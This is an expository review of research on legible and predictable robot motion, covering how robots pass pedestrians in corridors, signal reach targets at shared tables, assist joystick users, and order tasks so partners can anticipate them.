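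If the pedestrian is looking at a phone and walks straight on, the robot in the example will still pass with a gap of almost 0.8 metres, because at each update it detects the shortfall and makes up half of it. This takes time, so if the two first see each other when they are 2 metres apart, say because the pedestrian has just come out of an office, the final gap shrinks to 0.6 metres.

### When they pick the same wall

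In the example, both parties drifted to their own right, so they agreed on how to pass. When they disagree, the result is the awkward shuffle that most people know from corridors. The robot moves to its right, the pedestrian moves to her left, and they end up face to face again, closer to the same wall. Van den Berg and colleagues call this a reciprocal dance and describe it as fundamentally different from the zigzag above, since halving the correction does not prevent it. If both parties chose sides at random each time, half of all encounters would start with a clash, and one in eight would still be unresolved after three tries.

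Two robots that use the half-share rule will agree on a side if each picks the permitted velocity closest to its current one. Snape, van den Berg and colleagues explain in *The Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacle* why this often fails in practice. To make progress, a robot has to pick the permitted velocity closest to the one that leads to its goal, which may point in a different direction from its current velocity. A third robot may also be blocking the side it would have chosen. The two robots can then choose different sides, and in some configurations they could keep switching sides indefinitely.

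Snape and colleagues' solution discourages a robot from passing on the wrong side. A robot that is already slightly to one side of the line between the two options has a correct side to pass on. It does half of the avoiding if it takes that side and all of it if it tries the other. They ran this successfully on small wheeled robots, but all of those robots were following the same rule. A person in a corridor follows local custom, habit, or whatever the robot seems to be doing.

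### The robot that stops

A robot can also fail by being too careful. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary evasive moves, although a usable path typically exists. To people crossing the same room without difficulty, a robot standing still may well look broken.

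*Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can freeze even when it knows exactly where everyone is going to walk, so better predictions aren't enough to prevent freezing. Researchers had tried to make predictions more precise or cap their uncertainty, because uncertainty can make a робot's path seem blocked. If a planner's margin of error about a walker's position grows by 0.3 metres on each side for every second it looks ahead, then five seconds ahead the walker could be anywhere in a strip 3 metres wide, which is enough to block most corridors.

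Two people, each half a metre wide, are walking side by side down a corridor 2 metres wide. If they are evenly spaced, there are three gaps of about 33 centimetres, and a robot half a metre wide can't fit through any of them. A planner that treats their paths as fixed can't find a way past them. But the corridor has a metre of free space in total, so if the two people move over a little, the robot can pass easily. People do this for each other all the time, and Trautman and Krause call it joint collision avoidance.

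Their remedy is to predict the robot's and the people's paths together. The model assigns a probability to each combination of paths, one for each person and one for the robot, and combinations in which everyone makes some room can be likely. The robot then follows the path the model predicts for it, as if it were another member of the crowd.

Trautman tested this idea in a university dining hall at peak hours, over 488 runs. A version that also allowed for people having several possible destinations performed about as well as humans steering the robot by remote control, at densities close to one person per square metre. A planner that left out cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, even though it did not rely on people to adjust to it. Its evasive moves could be dangerous, and in one cafeteria run a robot hit the wall while trying to get out of people's way.

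The cooperative robot takes a different risk, since it sets off towards a gap that may not exist yet. If the group doesn't notice the robot or doesn't care to move, the robot has to stop late. *Frozone* (2020) describes a more cautious method, in which the robot predicts where it might get stuck and steers away from that area in advance. Robots using this method froze less often in tests, but the paper concludes that a robot can't avoid freezing altogether without human cooperation.

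### Showing a side early

If the robot depends on the pedestrian's cooperation, it helps if the pedestrian knows what the robot intends to do. It is most helpful for the robot to show which side it means to pass on, ideally before the two are close. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis, 2026) describes two ways of doing this.

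Social Momentum, a method that Mavrogiannis and other colleagues developed earlier, has the robot exaggerate its move to one side. It relies on the slight turn that two people make about the point midway between them as they pass. Seen from above, the turn is anticlockwise if each keeps right and clockwise if each keeps left. Angular momentum measures this turning. While the two are still directly in line, it is proportional to their distance apart multiplied by the speed at which they are separating sideways. If they are 8 metres apart and each drifts right at 0.1 metres per second, the product is 8 × 0.2, or 1.6. If both drift left at that speed, it is −1.6, and if they drift towards the same wall at the same speed, it is zero.

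The sign therefore shows which side they will pass on, and the size shows how clear this is. Social Momentum rewards the robot for increasing the size in whichever direction has begun to emerge. The robot gets no reward for mirroring the pedestrian's sidestep, so it has a reason to stop doing it.

Cathcart and colleagues (2023) use what they call nonlinear opinion dynamics to make a robot commit to a side quickly and visibly. The robot has an "opinion", a number x that is positive for one side, negative for the other and zero when it is undecided. The simplest equation of this kind is

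rate of change of x = −x + u × tanh(x)

where tanh is a function that rises steeply near zero and then levels off. The first term pulls the opinion back to neutral, and the second reinforces whatever lean it already has. When u is below 1, the pull wins and the robot stays undecided. When u is above 1, the slightest lean grows until it levels off, at about 1.9 or −1.9 if u is 2. A tiny sidestep by the pedestrian is then enough to settle the matter. Such a robot doesn't have to find one side better than the other in order to choose.

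### Destination or passing side

Goyal and colleagues compared several of these ideas in a mock hallway 2 metres wide and 5.8 metres long. Forty-five people, recruited from a university and 22 years old on average, walked back and forth to put coloured stickers on an easel at each end while a slim wheeled robot came the other way. Each person did five trials of six crossings, with a different navigation method in each trial and the order of methods balanced across people.

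All five methods used the same planner, which twenty times a second compared 250 possible paths over the next three seconds. It assumed that the person would keep walking at a constant velocity. That assumption causes the zigzag, so any improvement had to come from what the robot signalled. One method signalled nothing and only avoided collisions. Another rewarded motion that made the robot's destination obvious. A third signalled a passing side, which the researchers assigned at random and kept fixed for the encounter. A fourth also signalled a side but kept adapting it, choosing whichever side the person seemed less likely to take. The fifth was Social Momentum.

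To score a signal, the planner used the exponential formula for goal inference, with a low β standing for a distracted observer.

| Method | Competence (1–9) | Discomfort (1–9) | Conflict settled before closest approach | Robot's share of the avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social Momentum | 5.75 | 2.52 | 1.63 s | 23% |
| Adaptive side | 5.66 | 2.30 | 1.16 s | 19% |
| Fixed side | 5.05 | 2.95 | 1.22 s | 18% |
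| No signal | 5.05 | 2.53 | 0.28 s | 14% |
| Destination | 4.62 | 3.09 | 0.08 s | 9% |

People rated the two adaptive methods significantly more competent than the other three. Adaptive side caused significantly less discomfort than the two worst methods, fixed side and destination, but no other differences in discomfort were significant. The "conflict settled" column shows how long before their closest approach the robot and pedestrian were on course to pass at least 0.8 metres apart and stayed that way. Goyal and colleagues added this measure and the robot's share afterwards, as exploratory analyses, but the differences are large. With no signal or a destination signal, the robot and pedestrian settled who was going where at the last moment.

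Signalling the destination did not help. In a corridor, everyone already knows that the robot is heading for the other end, so nobody needs to infer it, and the clearest way for the robot to show it is to drive straight towards it. People said that this robot ignored where they were and "took the same path I was moving". They also changed speed more abruptly beside it than beside any of the three robots that signalled a side (p < .01), and found it more mentally and physically demanding than the adaptive ones.

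The fixed-side robot chose its side at random, so it wasn't yielding to the person or following local custom. Its results therefore come closest to showing what a clear signal does by itself. People walked significantly more smoothly beside it than beside the robot with no signal, and conflicts ended almost a second sooner. Yet both robots got the same competence rating, 5.05. One participant called the fixed-side robot "aimless", although it was signalling an aim, which it had picked without regard to the person in front of it.

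A clear signal seems to have been enough to help people walk, but they gave the robot credit only when it also adapted to them. They may have liked the adaptation itself, or simply that the adaptive robots kept out of their way more. The adaptive side method chose the side the person was leaving free, which is a courtesy as well as a signal, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the two.

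Custom alone doesn't explain the ratings. Across all methods, the robot and pedestrian passed on the customary side in 69% of encounters. The figure was higher for the destination robot (81%) and the robot with no signal (76%), probably because people chose the side. Yet these robots were among the worst rated.

Of the five robots, Social Momentum did the most avoiding, but still less than a quarter of it, and the people did the rest. This may be partly because the robot moved at only 0.33 metres per second, about a third of walking pace. A planner that assumed equal shares would have underestimated how much these pedestrians would do to avoid the robot, which in this case would have been a safe error.

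When asked whether they could tell quickly and accurately where the robot wanted to go, people gave similar answers for all five methods, which looks odd for a study of legibility. The most likely explanation is that the question covered only where the robot was going, which was always the other end of the hallway, and not how it would get past the pedestrian.

Lichtenthäler and Kirsch (2014), in *Goal-Predictability vs. Trajectory-Predictability*, had already studied the predictability of a robot's goal and of its trajectory separately. They reanalysed a pilot experiment in which 16 people watched simulated videos of a robot crossing a person's path in an office. Each video stopped just before the crossing, and viewers predicted which of three tables the robot was heading for and how it would change direction. The viewers then watched the rest of the video and rated the robot for safety,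 comfort and reliability.

How safe, comfortable and reliable viewers found the robot had no measurable connection with whether they had guessed the right table (correlations of −0.08, 0.03 and 0.001). These ratings did correlate with whether viewers had guessed its next movement (0.24, 0.23 and 0.28), and more strongly with whether it did what they expected (0.30, 0.36 and 0.41). The correlations are modest, and they pool 192 ratings from only 16 people, who were watching a screen and had nothing to avoid. But they agree with the hallway study in suggesting that a passer-by can feel uneasy about a robot when its goal is clear but its next step is not.

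The pilot also differs from experiments on robot arms, where making a goal clear and moving as people expect can conflict. In the path-crossing videos, the two had a weak positive correlation (0.16). Goyal and colleagues cite a virtual path-crossing experiment by Lichtenthäler, Lorenz and Kirsch (2012) as evidence that legible motion improves people's trust and sense of safety when they share a task with a robot.

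### Distracted walkers

Real pedestrians often aren't watching, so Goyal and colleagues ran a second study with 45 new people who were distracted. As they walked the same hallway and placed stickers, they listened to a spoken passage through earbuds and answered questions about it on a phone. The robot used Social Momentum, the adaptive side method or no signal. The researchers compared the results with those of the undistracted people from the first study.

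When distracted, people rated the task about twice as mentally demanding (8.6 against 4.1 on a 21-point scale) and walked more slowly, at 0.96 metres per second instead of 1.11. None of their ratings of the robots now differed significantly between the three methods.

They still walked differently, changing speed less abruptly beside Social Momentum than beside the robot with no signal (p < .05). Conflicts were settled 2.35 seconds before the closest approach with Social Momentum, 1.78 seconds with the adaptive side and 0.81 seconds with no signal, and all of these differences were significant. A person can apparently respond to a robot's sidestep while barely thinking about the robot. Goyal and colleagues suggest that distracted people may rely on movement at the edge of their vision.

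The statistics don't show that distraction removes the effect of good signalling on people's opinions. A difference that is significant in one group but not in another may still be the same size in both. When the researchers tested directly whether distraction changed the effect of the methods, they found no evidence of it for any measure. Distracted people also gave more uniform ratings, perhaps because they found the robot acceptable and were thinking about other things. A larger study might still find that they preferred Social Momentum.

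Questionnaires alone are therefore a poor guide for robot designers. Distracted walkers rated a robot that gives no signal as highly as one that lets people plan their route a second and a half sooner. Walking smoothness is also a poor guide on its own, because people walked about as smoothly around the "aimless" robot, which chose its side at random, as around the adaptive ones.

### What comfort depends on

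The hallway robot was so slow that few people could have felt threatened by it. Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) tested a faster one in *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*. Thirty-two volunteers each met it head-on five times in a corridor 3.2 metres wide. For each volunteer, the robot always moved at either 1.4 metres per second, a normal walking pace, or 2.8. They believed it was driving itself, but an operator was steering it by remote control. After each encounter, the volunteers rated their comfort from 1 to 5.

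The average rating was 4.04 at the lower speed and 3.56 at the higher. Designers usually try to keep people comfortable by keeping the robot at a distance, and comfort did depend on how close it came, especially below about half a metre. But the best single predictor was projected time to collision, which is the distance between robot and person divided by the speed at which they are closing. A robot 2 metres away scores 2 seconds if the gap is closing at 1 metre per second and half a second if it is closing at 4. The lowest value reached during an encounter had a correlation of 0.27 with comfort, against 0.22 for the smallest distance and 0.21 for speed. (The measure used here, distance correlation, runs from 0 to 1 and also picks up relationships that aren't straight lines.)

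These three figures are all moderate and too close together to support a firm ranking. Jafari and colleagues also combined six such measurements into a single predictor of whether a person was comfortable. The odds that a person was comfortable were 3.67 times as high when it predicted comfort as when it didn't. But the predictor was right in only 66% of encounters, and always guessing "comfortable" would have been right in just under 66%, since people were comfortable in 95 of the 145 encounters used. The researchers also tested the predictor on the same data they had used to build it, which gave it an advantage.

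In *Stability and Comfort in Mobile Robot-Pedestrian Interactions*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) let the robot drive itself as well. The 32 participants are almost certainly the same people as in the other study, because their ages, sexes and prior trust ratings match, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence. The robot used a social force model, in which it moves as though people and walls pushed it away and its destination pulled it forward. In a modified version, the push depended on projected time to collision.

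The modified robot moved more slowly near people, kept further away (0.99 metres at the closest point instead of 0.73) and left more time before a possible collision (1.01 seconds instead of 0.58). People rated it more comfortable, with a median of 4 instead of 3.

They were more comfortable still with the remote-controlled robot at walking pace. It came about as close as the modified one and left less time before a collision, so it should have done no better on any of the measurements meant to explain comfort. The operators could only steer, because the researchers had fixed the speed after pilot runs in which operators often slowed down near people. The difference in comfort is borderline (p = .05, from the 16 people who met both), but the difference in perceived smoothness is clearer, with a median rating of 5 for the remote-controlled robot and 4 for the modified one (p < .005).

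Jafari and colleagues think smoothness accounts for the extra comfort, though they say nobody yet knows what makes a robot's movement look smooth to a pedestrian. Perhaps the operators picked a side early and stuck to it, while the force model kept adjusting as the person moved. A simple test would be to compare how often each one changed direction before passing.

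## A robot arm reaching for one of two objects

In the hallway, people knew where the robot was going and needed to know which side it would pass on, but at a shared table they often don't know which object it is reaching for. Suppose a person and a robot are clearing the last two cups from a table, and the robot's arm starts to move. The person should pick up the other cup, but first she has to work out which one that is. If the arm takes the most efficient path, she may have to wait through much of its reach to find out.

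### Why the cheapest reach is hard to read

Suppose two cups stand 18 centimetres apart, and a robot's hand starts 40 centimetres in front of the midpoint between them. If the robot's objective is to reach the right-hand cup with as little hand movement as possible, it will move its hand 41 centimetres in a straight line. This path is predictable, because most people who knew the target would expect it. But after the first 10 centimetres, the hand has moved only about 2 centimetres to the right, and a direct reach for the left-hand cup would have begun almost the same way.

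In 2013, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa proposed a measure of how well a movement avoids this problem. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, explain it in full. It assumes an observer who keeps updating the probability of each target by the exponential rule for inferring goals. A movement's legibility is the average probability of the true target over the whole reach, with early moments weighted more:

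legibility = ∫ P(true target | motion so far) × f(t) dt ÷ ∫ f(t) dt

Here f(t) is the weight given to moment t. A simple choice is T − t, the time remaining in a reach that lasts T seconds. Any successful reach makes its target clear by the end, so reaches differ mostly in how clear they make it early on.

For simplicity, suppose the reach takes 4 seconds and the observer's probabilities count only at 1, 2 and 3 seconds, with weights of 3, 2 and 1. The two cups are equally likely at first, and β is 0.5 per centimetre of detour. After one second of the straight reach to the right-hand cup, the hand has travelled 10.25 centimetres and is 32.04 centimetres from the left-hand cup. The total path to the left-hand cup would now be 42.29 centimetres instead of 41, a detour of 1.29. The relative likelihoods of the right and left cups are 1 and exp(−0.645), or 0.52, which gives the right-hand cup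 a probability of 66%.

The hand could also swing out a little. It would be 7 centimetres to the right of its starting point after one second and 11 centimetres after two and three seconds, then come back to the cup, which is 9 centimetres to the right.

| Reach | Right cup after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Legibility | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 66% | 86% | 99% | 0.78 | 41 cm |
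| Curved | 88% | 98% | 99.8% | 0.93 | 43 cm |

The curved reach is about 2 centimetres longer than the straight one, and it lets the observer identify the target after one second instead of two. It is also less predictable, because someone who already knows the target would consider it only about a third as likely as the straight reach.

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test whether real observers agree with the scores. They filmed a straight and a curved reach by each of three characters: a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human. HERB's curved reach scored slightly higher than its straight one for legibility (0.67 versus 0.63) but lower for predictability (0.42 versus 0.54). Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the target. On a scale where earlier correct answers score higher, the average was 6.75 for curved reaches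 and 5.73 for straight ones (p = .019), though the effect was small.

Other participants drew the path they expected before watching the video, then rated how well the real one matched. The straight reach matched better for the dot and the human, but not for HERB, for which the drawings were split between straight lines and curves. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people what they expected of HERB, they got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would come in from the side to avoid knocking over the other object, and another thought it would push against that object for support. The researchers had expected a straight line to be predictable because they assumed everyone would expect the robot to save effort in the same way. But each of these people had a different mental model of the robot's body, so the robot would need a different path to be predictable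 to each of them.

### When the curve goes too far

The legibility score doesn't limit exaggeration. If the hand shot 60 centimetres to the right in its first second, it would have to travel at least 120 centimetres to reach a cup 41 centimetres away. The formula would still give the right-hand cup a probability of 99.97%, because going to the left-hand cup from there would take even longer. Any effort the swing wastes for both targets cancels out of the score. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa proved that with two targets and the measure of effort they used, a program that keeps improving the score can make the path arbitrarily unpredictable.

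A real observer would probably also consider that the robot might want neither cup. Suppose she first gives this a probability of 1%, and thinks a robot that wanted neither cup would be as likely to make any movement as a robot that wanted one of them would be to make a 10-centimetre detour. Her probability for "neither" then falls to about 0.02% after one second of the gentle curve, but rises to practically 100% after one second of the wild swing.

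Dragan and Srinivasa make the path as legible as possible while keeping its cost below a fixed limit. They call the permitted set of paths a "trust region", a standard term in optimisation for the area where a model is reliable. The term does not refer to people's trust in the robot.

To find a good cost limit, the researchers made seven slow videos of a dot moving towards one of two targets. One showed the straight path, and the other six used limits that doubled from 10 to 320. They recruited 320 people online, each of whom watched one video and stopped it when confident of the target. This gave 297 usable responses. Every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the straight path. Legibility peaked at a limit of 40 and then levelled off, though the researchers had expected it to fall.

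The stopping times explained why it hadn't. With the highest limit, people either guessed almost at once or waited until the end, so the score missed any confusion in between. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of a video and then answered. They were more confident and more often right at a limit of 40 than at 0 or 320. (The paper gives p = 0.45 for the pairwise difference in confidence, but this is almost certainly a misprint, because the test statistic beside it would be significant.) People who saw the 320 version also believed much more strongly that the dot was heading for neither target (p < .001). So an agent that tries too hard to show its goal can seem to have a different goal or no goal at all.

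The best limit depends on the scene. The arm needs a wider curve when the cups are closer together, and in some scenes no curve helps. If three cups stand in a row, a straight reach for the middle one is the most legible, because a bend to either side would point to a neighbouring cup.

### Crowded tables

Most real tables hold more than two objects. In *Through the Clutter*, Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024) had 40 people watch two-armed Baxter robots at a table reach for objects in two layouts, one with five objects in a row and the other with 20 close together. The arm paused along the way, and participants ranked the objects they thought it was reaching for.

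The researchers compared two legible planners. The established one kept the hand high until it was above the target, then lowered it. The new one treated the target as attracting the hand and every other object as repelling it, and adjusted the repulsion for how cluttered the table was. The two did about equally well with five objects. With 20, people's first guesses were significantly further from the target than with five under both planners, though the new one did better. After the first part of a reach, participants often still didn't know which object it was for.

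Some of the drop is unavoidable, since 20 objects leave more ways to be wrong than five. But the result also shows that equal performance on a tidy table doesn't necessarily carry over to a messy one. Participants found the new planner's sharp turns confusing, and many recommended straight lines, which legible motion was meant to improve on.

Expecting people to identify one object among many may also be unrealistic. Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues describe a second experiment in *Investigating Non-Verbal Cues in Cluttered Environments*, in which 44 people worked in pairs, without a robot, picking numbered objects off a crowded table. Several said they couldn't consistently tell which object their partner wanted but could quickly tell which group it was in, and that this helped them avoid collisions. Many also avoided the problem by taking turns, with one partner waiting until the other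 was out of the way. A robot arm might be legible enough if it shows early which group it is reaching for and then waits its turn.

### Making tea with a robot

The tests of single reaches show that people can tell sooner which object the robot is reaching for when its arm follows a curved path, but they don't show that this helps people work with the robot. In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people from the local community prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot. The robot fetched a coloured cup, and the person collected the ingredients for that colour, starting sooner if they recognised early which cup the robot was reaching for.

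Each round had four orders. People knew the robot would take the two front cups before the two back cups, so they had to guess only on the first and third orders. The front cups stood far apart, which made the first order easy. The back cups stood close together and further from the robot, so the third order was the main test. After a practice round, each person did one round with each of three kinds of motion, in a sequence balanced across people. The experimenters called them three "programs" and made every reach take the same amount of time.

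- **Functional motion** reached the cup without hitting anything. The planner tried random arm positions and linked them until it found a route, then shortened the result somewhat.
- **Predictable motion** took the efficient, direct path to the cup.
- **Legible motion** maximised the legibility score, so the arm swung away from the wrong cup.

Any path that reached the cup without a collision met the functional planner's objective, so a direct reach and a meandering one were equally good. Random sampling decided between them, much as it had for the car that served only the human driver. The researchers also generated several functional paths for each reach and used the least legible one, so the functional motion in the experiment may have been less legible than it usually is.

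The main measure was coordination time, which ran from the robot's first movement until the person named the right cup or reached for the right ingredients. On the third order, compared with predictable motion, functional motion made coordination time significantly longer (p < .0001) and legible motion made it 33% shorter (p = .01). Seventeen of the 18 people were faster with legible motion than with predictable motion. On the first order, where the cups stood far apart, legible motion had no advantage.

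Although 15 of the 18 people finished the task sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, the difference was not significant (p = .27). Video recordings showed that one reason was that some people recognised the cup early and began collecting ingredients, but then looked back at the robot to check. They didn't fully rely on what they had recognised, and checking used up part of the time they had gained.

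Participants rated functional motion significantly lower than predictable and legible motion on every scale, including fluency, trust, and a combined scale of safety and comfort. Legible motion tended to score higher than predictable motion, especially for fluency, but none of these differences was significant. When they had to choose, 12 of the 18 participants preferred the legible program, and it did significantly better than the predictable one on a combined score for speed, ease and preference.

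To explain the random path of functional motion, people said that the robot was choosing a cup at random, that it was searching before it decided, that it had its own agenda, or that it had tricked them. One participant liked functional motion best, and a couple rated it the most intelligent of the three programs. So a random path didn't always look irrational. Some people explained it by attributing intentions to the robot, but that explanation doesn't help predict which cup it will take.

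### How people came to expect the curve

In theory, the direct reach was more predictable and the curved reach was more legible, but participants tended to rate the curved reach higher on both. Across all ratings, predictability and legibility had a correlation of 0.91. Some participants called the curved reach "natural", "direct" or even "efficient". Some called the direct reach inefficient, or wrongly said that it had started out towards the wrong cup.

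Dragan and colleagues conclude that people rationalised the motion. Once a movement had helped them find the cup, they took it to be the one they would have expected. The correlation alone is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it pools all three kinds of motion. People disliked functional motion on both scales, which would produce a high correlation even if nobody had rationalised anything. The descriptions of the direct reach are stronger evidence, because people got its path wrong.

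A small online follow-up supports the explanation. Sixteen people, who had no ingredients to collect and no cup to guess, first watched a reach from the practice round and imagined what the robot would do in the test. They then saw both reaches and chose the direct one as the better match about 70% of the time (p = .0251). That p-value matches a one-sided test on 22 out of 32 choices, which suggests that each person chose twice. A two-sided test would give p = .05, so the result is suggestive at best.

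If the explanation is right, asking people after a shared task whether the robot moved as they expected partly measures how easy the robot was to work with, and observers don't judge efficiency by distance alone. The curved reach was worse by the standard of effort the researchers assumed people would use, but people who benefited from it remembered it as the sensible way to move. A robot may be able to make a little extra effort for its partner without looking irrational, if the partner notices the benefit.

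### Whether a readable arm feels safer

*Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that work together, reports that legible motion in the tea experiment cut the time people needed to infer the goal by 33% but did not improve perceived safety. The original paper supports this only for legible motion compared with predictable motion, and the 33% applies only to the order where the cups stood close together. People felt significantly safer and more comfortable with either legible or predictable motion than with functional motion.

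The safety result is also less precise than the timing result. The safety scale combined four statements, including "I believe the robot likes me." With 18 people, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Most participants were surprisingly comfortable beside the erratic arm, and complained that it was hard to coordinate with, not that it felt dangerous. Dragan and colleagues suspect that people trusted the robot too much because they were in a laboratory. If so, participants had little fear that clearer movement could reduce.

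The effect on felt safety is probably weaker, because knowing which cup the arm will reach for tells a person which ingredients to fetch, but she may be more worried about whether the arm will hit her. That depends on how fast and how close it comes, and a direct reach is already smooth. The hallway walkers' comfort likewise depended partly on how soon a collision would have happened. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that one unexplained lunge could outweigh many ordinary trials, so an arm with a good average legibility score could still make people nervous.

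Among the human pairs at the crowded table, people who found their partner's movements more legible also tended to trust the partner more (a correlation of 0.58) and to feel safer (0.47). But these ratings came from the same questionnaire, and someone who gets on well with a partner may rate everything higher. The experiment did not vary how legibly anyone moved, so it can't show that clearer movement caused the trust.

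These results give designers good reason to replace erratic motion with smoother motion, which improved both trust and felt safety in the tea experiment. Going further, from a direct reach to a legible one, saves people time when the target is ambiguous, but there is much less evidence that it makes them feel safer or trust the robot more.

### Correcting a capable robot

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied when people step in to correct a robot. In their experiment, reported in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people supervised an arm that placed coloured shapes in holes of the same colour. Participants could take hold of the arm and push it towards another hole. They believed that the robot was learning from them and that their pay depended on its success, but its paths were fixed in advance and everyone got the maximum pay.

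Each person supervised 64 placements. Without help, the competent robot would have got 75% of them right and the incompetent one 25%. The arm moved legibly, predictably, or illegibly. In the illegible condition, it first headed towards holes it did not plan to use. Ten people supervised each combination of competence and motion.

Wang and colleagues expected people to trust the competent robot more and so to correct it later. They also expected people to miss more of its real mistakes. All of this turned out the other way round:

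| | Competent robot | Incompetent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first correction, legible motion | 13.6 s | 14.8 s |
| Time to first correction, predictable motion | 13.5 s | 14.3 s |
| Correct placements that people "corrected" | 9.8% | 2.0% |
| Mistakes that people let pass | 2.8% | 11.3% |

All the differences in the table are significant, but the timing tests overstate the certainty because they treat each correction as independent, even though many came from the same person. This problem does not affect the two error rates.

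Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the competent robot to a higher standard and stepped in at the first sign that it might fall short, while they gave the incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. The incompetent robot needed three times as many corrections, but fatigue doesn't seem to explain why people let mistakes pass, since they missed more in the first half of the experiment than in the second.

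A good record therefore doesn't guarantee that people will leave a robot alone when it does something odd. A supervisor who trusts a capable robot may, because of that trust, read an unusual movement as a fault. Legible curves alone did not seem to provoke such corrections, because people stepped in at almost the same time whether the competent robot moved legibly or predictably. Legibility also didn't significantly improve people's accuracy in judging when to step in. With only ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a real benefit. People may also have recognised the hole sooner but waited to see whether the arm would really go there.

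### Sharing control of the arm

In the experiments so far, the robot showed its own target, but some assistive arms have to show which object they have inferred the user wants. A person with limited movement steers with a joystick, and the robot infers her target and blends its own command with hers. If the robot helps by taking the shortest path and two objects lie in nearly the same direction, she can't tell whether it has inferred the right one, so she has to keep steering in case it hasn't.

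Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, adapted legibility to this problem. Because the user can change direction at any time, their program cannot plan a whole legible path in advance, so it scores one small movement at a time:

legibility of a movement = log P(movement | inferred target) − log P(movement | most likely rival)

The score is zero when the movement suits both objects equally well, and positive when it suits the inferred target better. The program multiplies this score by an adjustable weight and adds the result to a score for getting closer to the target. It also takes more control when its confidence is high and the hand is near the target, and takes full control if the user lets go of the stick.

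In a simulation with two close targets, 20 people answered questions halfway through each attempt. With ordinary assistance, they identified the target the robot had inferred 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. This rose to 96% with a moderate weight on legibility and 99% with a high weight. People found the high weight the most intuitive, but rated it no better than the moderate one for collaboration, and some said it was too assertive. The right amount of exaggeration seems to depend on both who is in control and what the observer can read.

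Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two small boxes 8 centimetres apart, five times with ordinary assistance and five times with legible assistance.

| | Ordinary assistance | Legible assistance |
|---|---|---|
| How intuitive (1–10) | 5.1 | 8.3 |
| How well they collaborated (1–10) | 5.3 | 8.2 |
| Average joystick input | 20.0 | 14.5 |
| Time per reach | 9.9 s | 11.1 s |

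Joystick input fell by 27%, and each reach took 12% longer. The extra second or so is probably worthwhile for someone who finds steering tiring. The fall in input also shows that people relied more on the robot. Liu and colleagues did not measure trust or felt safety, so people may have steered less because they trusted the robot more, or simply because they could see that it was going the right way.

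That reliance is justified only if the robot has inferred the right object, and Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when it is confident about the wrong one. A clear movement towards the wrong object should help the user notice the mistake early. But with the settings they used, the robot also cuts the user's share of control from 60% to 20% when it is confident and close to its inferred target, so she has less control when she needs to pull the arm away.

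## A robot whose efficient order of tasks looked random

A person who can tell which object a robot is reaching for may still not know what it will do next. If the robot has five stops and she has to be ready at the later ones, she needs to guess their order. That can be hard even if she knows the whole job and that the robot prefers short routes, because several orders may be almost equally short. In *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018) looked for orders that a partner can guess after seeing the first stop or two.

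### Three plants to water

Suppose a robot has to water three plants. The near plant is 7 metres straight ahead. The left and right plants stand beyond it, each 5 metres from the near plant and 8 metres from each other. The shortest route is 20 metres and visits the near plant first, then the other two in either order. When the robot is at the near plant, a gardener who wants to reach the last plant before it does can't tell which plant that will be.

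The robot could instead go first to the left plant, which is 10.8 metres away. From there, visiting the near plant and then the right one adds 10 metres, while the reverse order adds 13. The gardener can now make a good guess at the order, and the whole route is only 0.8 metres longer than the shortest one.

Fisac and colleagues define the t-predictability of a plan as the probability that an observer who knows the overall goal, and has seen the first t actions, correctly infers all the rest. They assume that the observer expects cheap plans, by the same exponential rule that people seem to use for inferring goals:

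t-predictability = exp(−β × cost of the actual remainder) ÷ sum of exp(−β × cost) over all possible remainders

With β at 1 per metre, the two routes compare like this:

| Order | Length | Probability of a right guess before the robot moves | After the first plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near, left, right | 20.0 m | 34% | 50% |
| Left, near, right | 20.8 m | 16% | 95% |

The longer route is harder to guess in advance but much easier to guess after the first stop, so the best route for a partner depends on when she has to predict it.

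The car that wavered between lanes was choosing at random among tied plans, but a robot can be hard to predict even without a tie. If the right plant stood 10 centimetres closer to the near one, the robot would have a single shortest route and would follow it. With the robot at the near plant, the gardener would still see only a 52% chance of it going to the right plant next.

A robot making a legible reach reveals a fixed target, but here the robot can also change how its plan ends. It looks for an ending that is easy to guess and first steps that suggest it. Fisac and colleagues note that the same idea applied to movement would send a robot through the narrower of two passages, because that passage leaves fewer ways to continue.

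The formula's weakness is that the cost of the first t actions cancels out. A planner that maximises t-predictability will therefore take any detour at the start if it makes the remaining actions easier to predict. With three plants and t = 2, only one plant remains after the first two actions, so every order scores 100%. The planner could then pick the longest route, at 23.8 metres, as easily as the shortest.

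### When people had to guess

Fisac and colleagues recruited 242 people online and kept the 200 who passed their attention checks. Each trial showed a square with five or six targets and a robot that had to visit them all. One group predicted the robot's whole route before it moved, another predicted the rest after it reached one target, and a third after it reached two. Every participant worked with three robots on the same 15 layouts. The optimal robot took the shortest route, and the other two maximised 1-predictability and 2-predictability. After each guess, participants watched the robot finish.

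Each group predicted best with the robot designed for the number of targets that group had seen. These advantages were significant (p < .001), except that people who had seen two targets did not do significantly better with the 2-predictable robot than with the 1-predictable one (p = .56). The optimal robot stayed hard to predict, and people who had seen two of its targets did not predict the rest significantly better than people who had seen one (p = .11).

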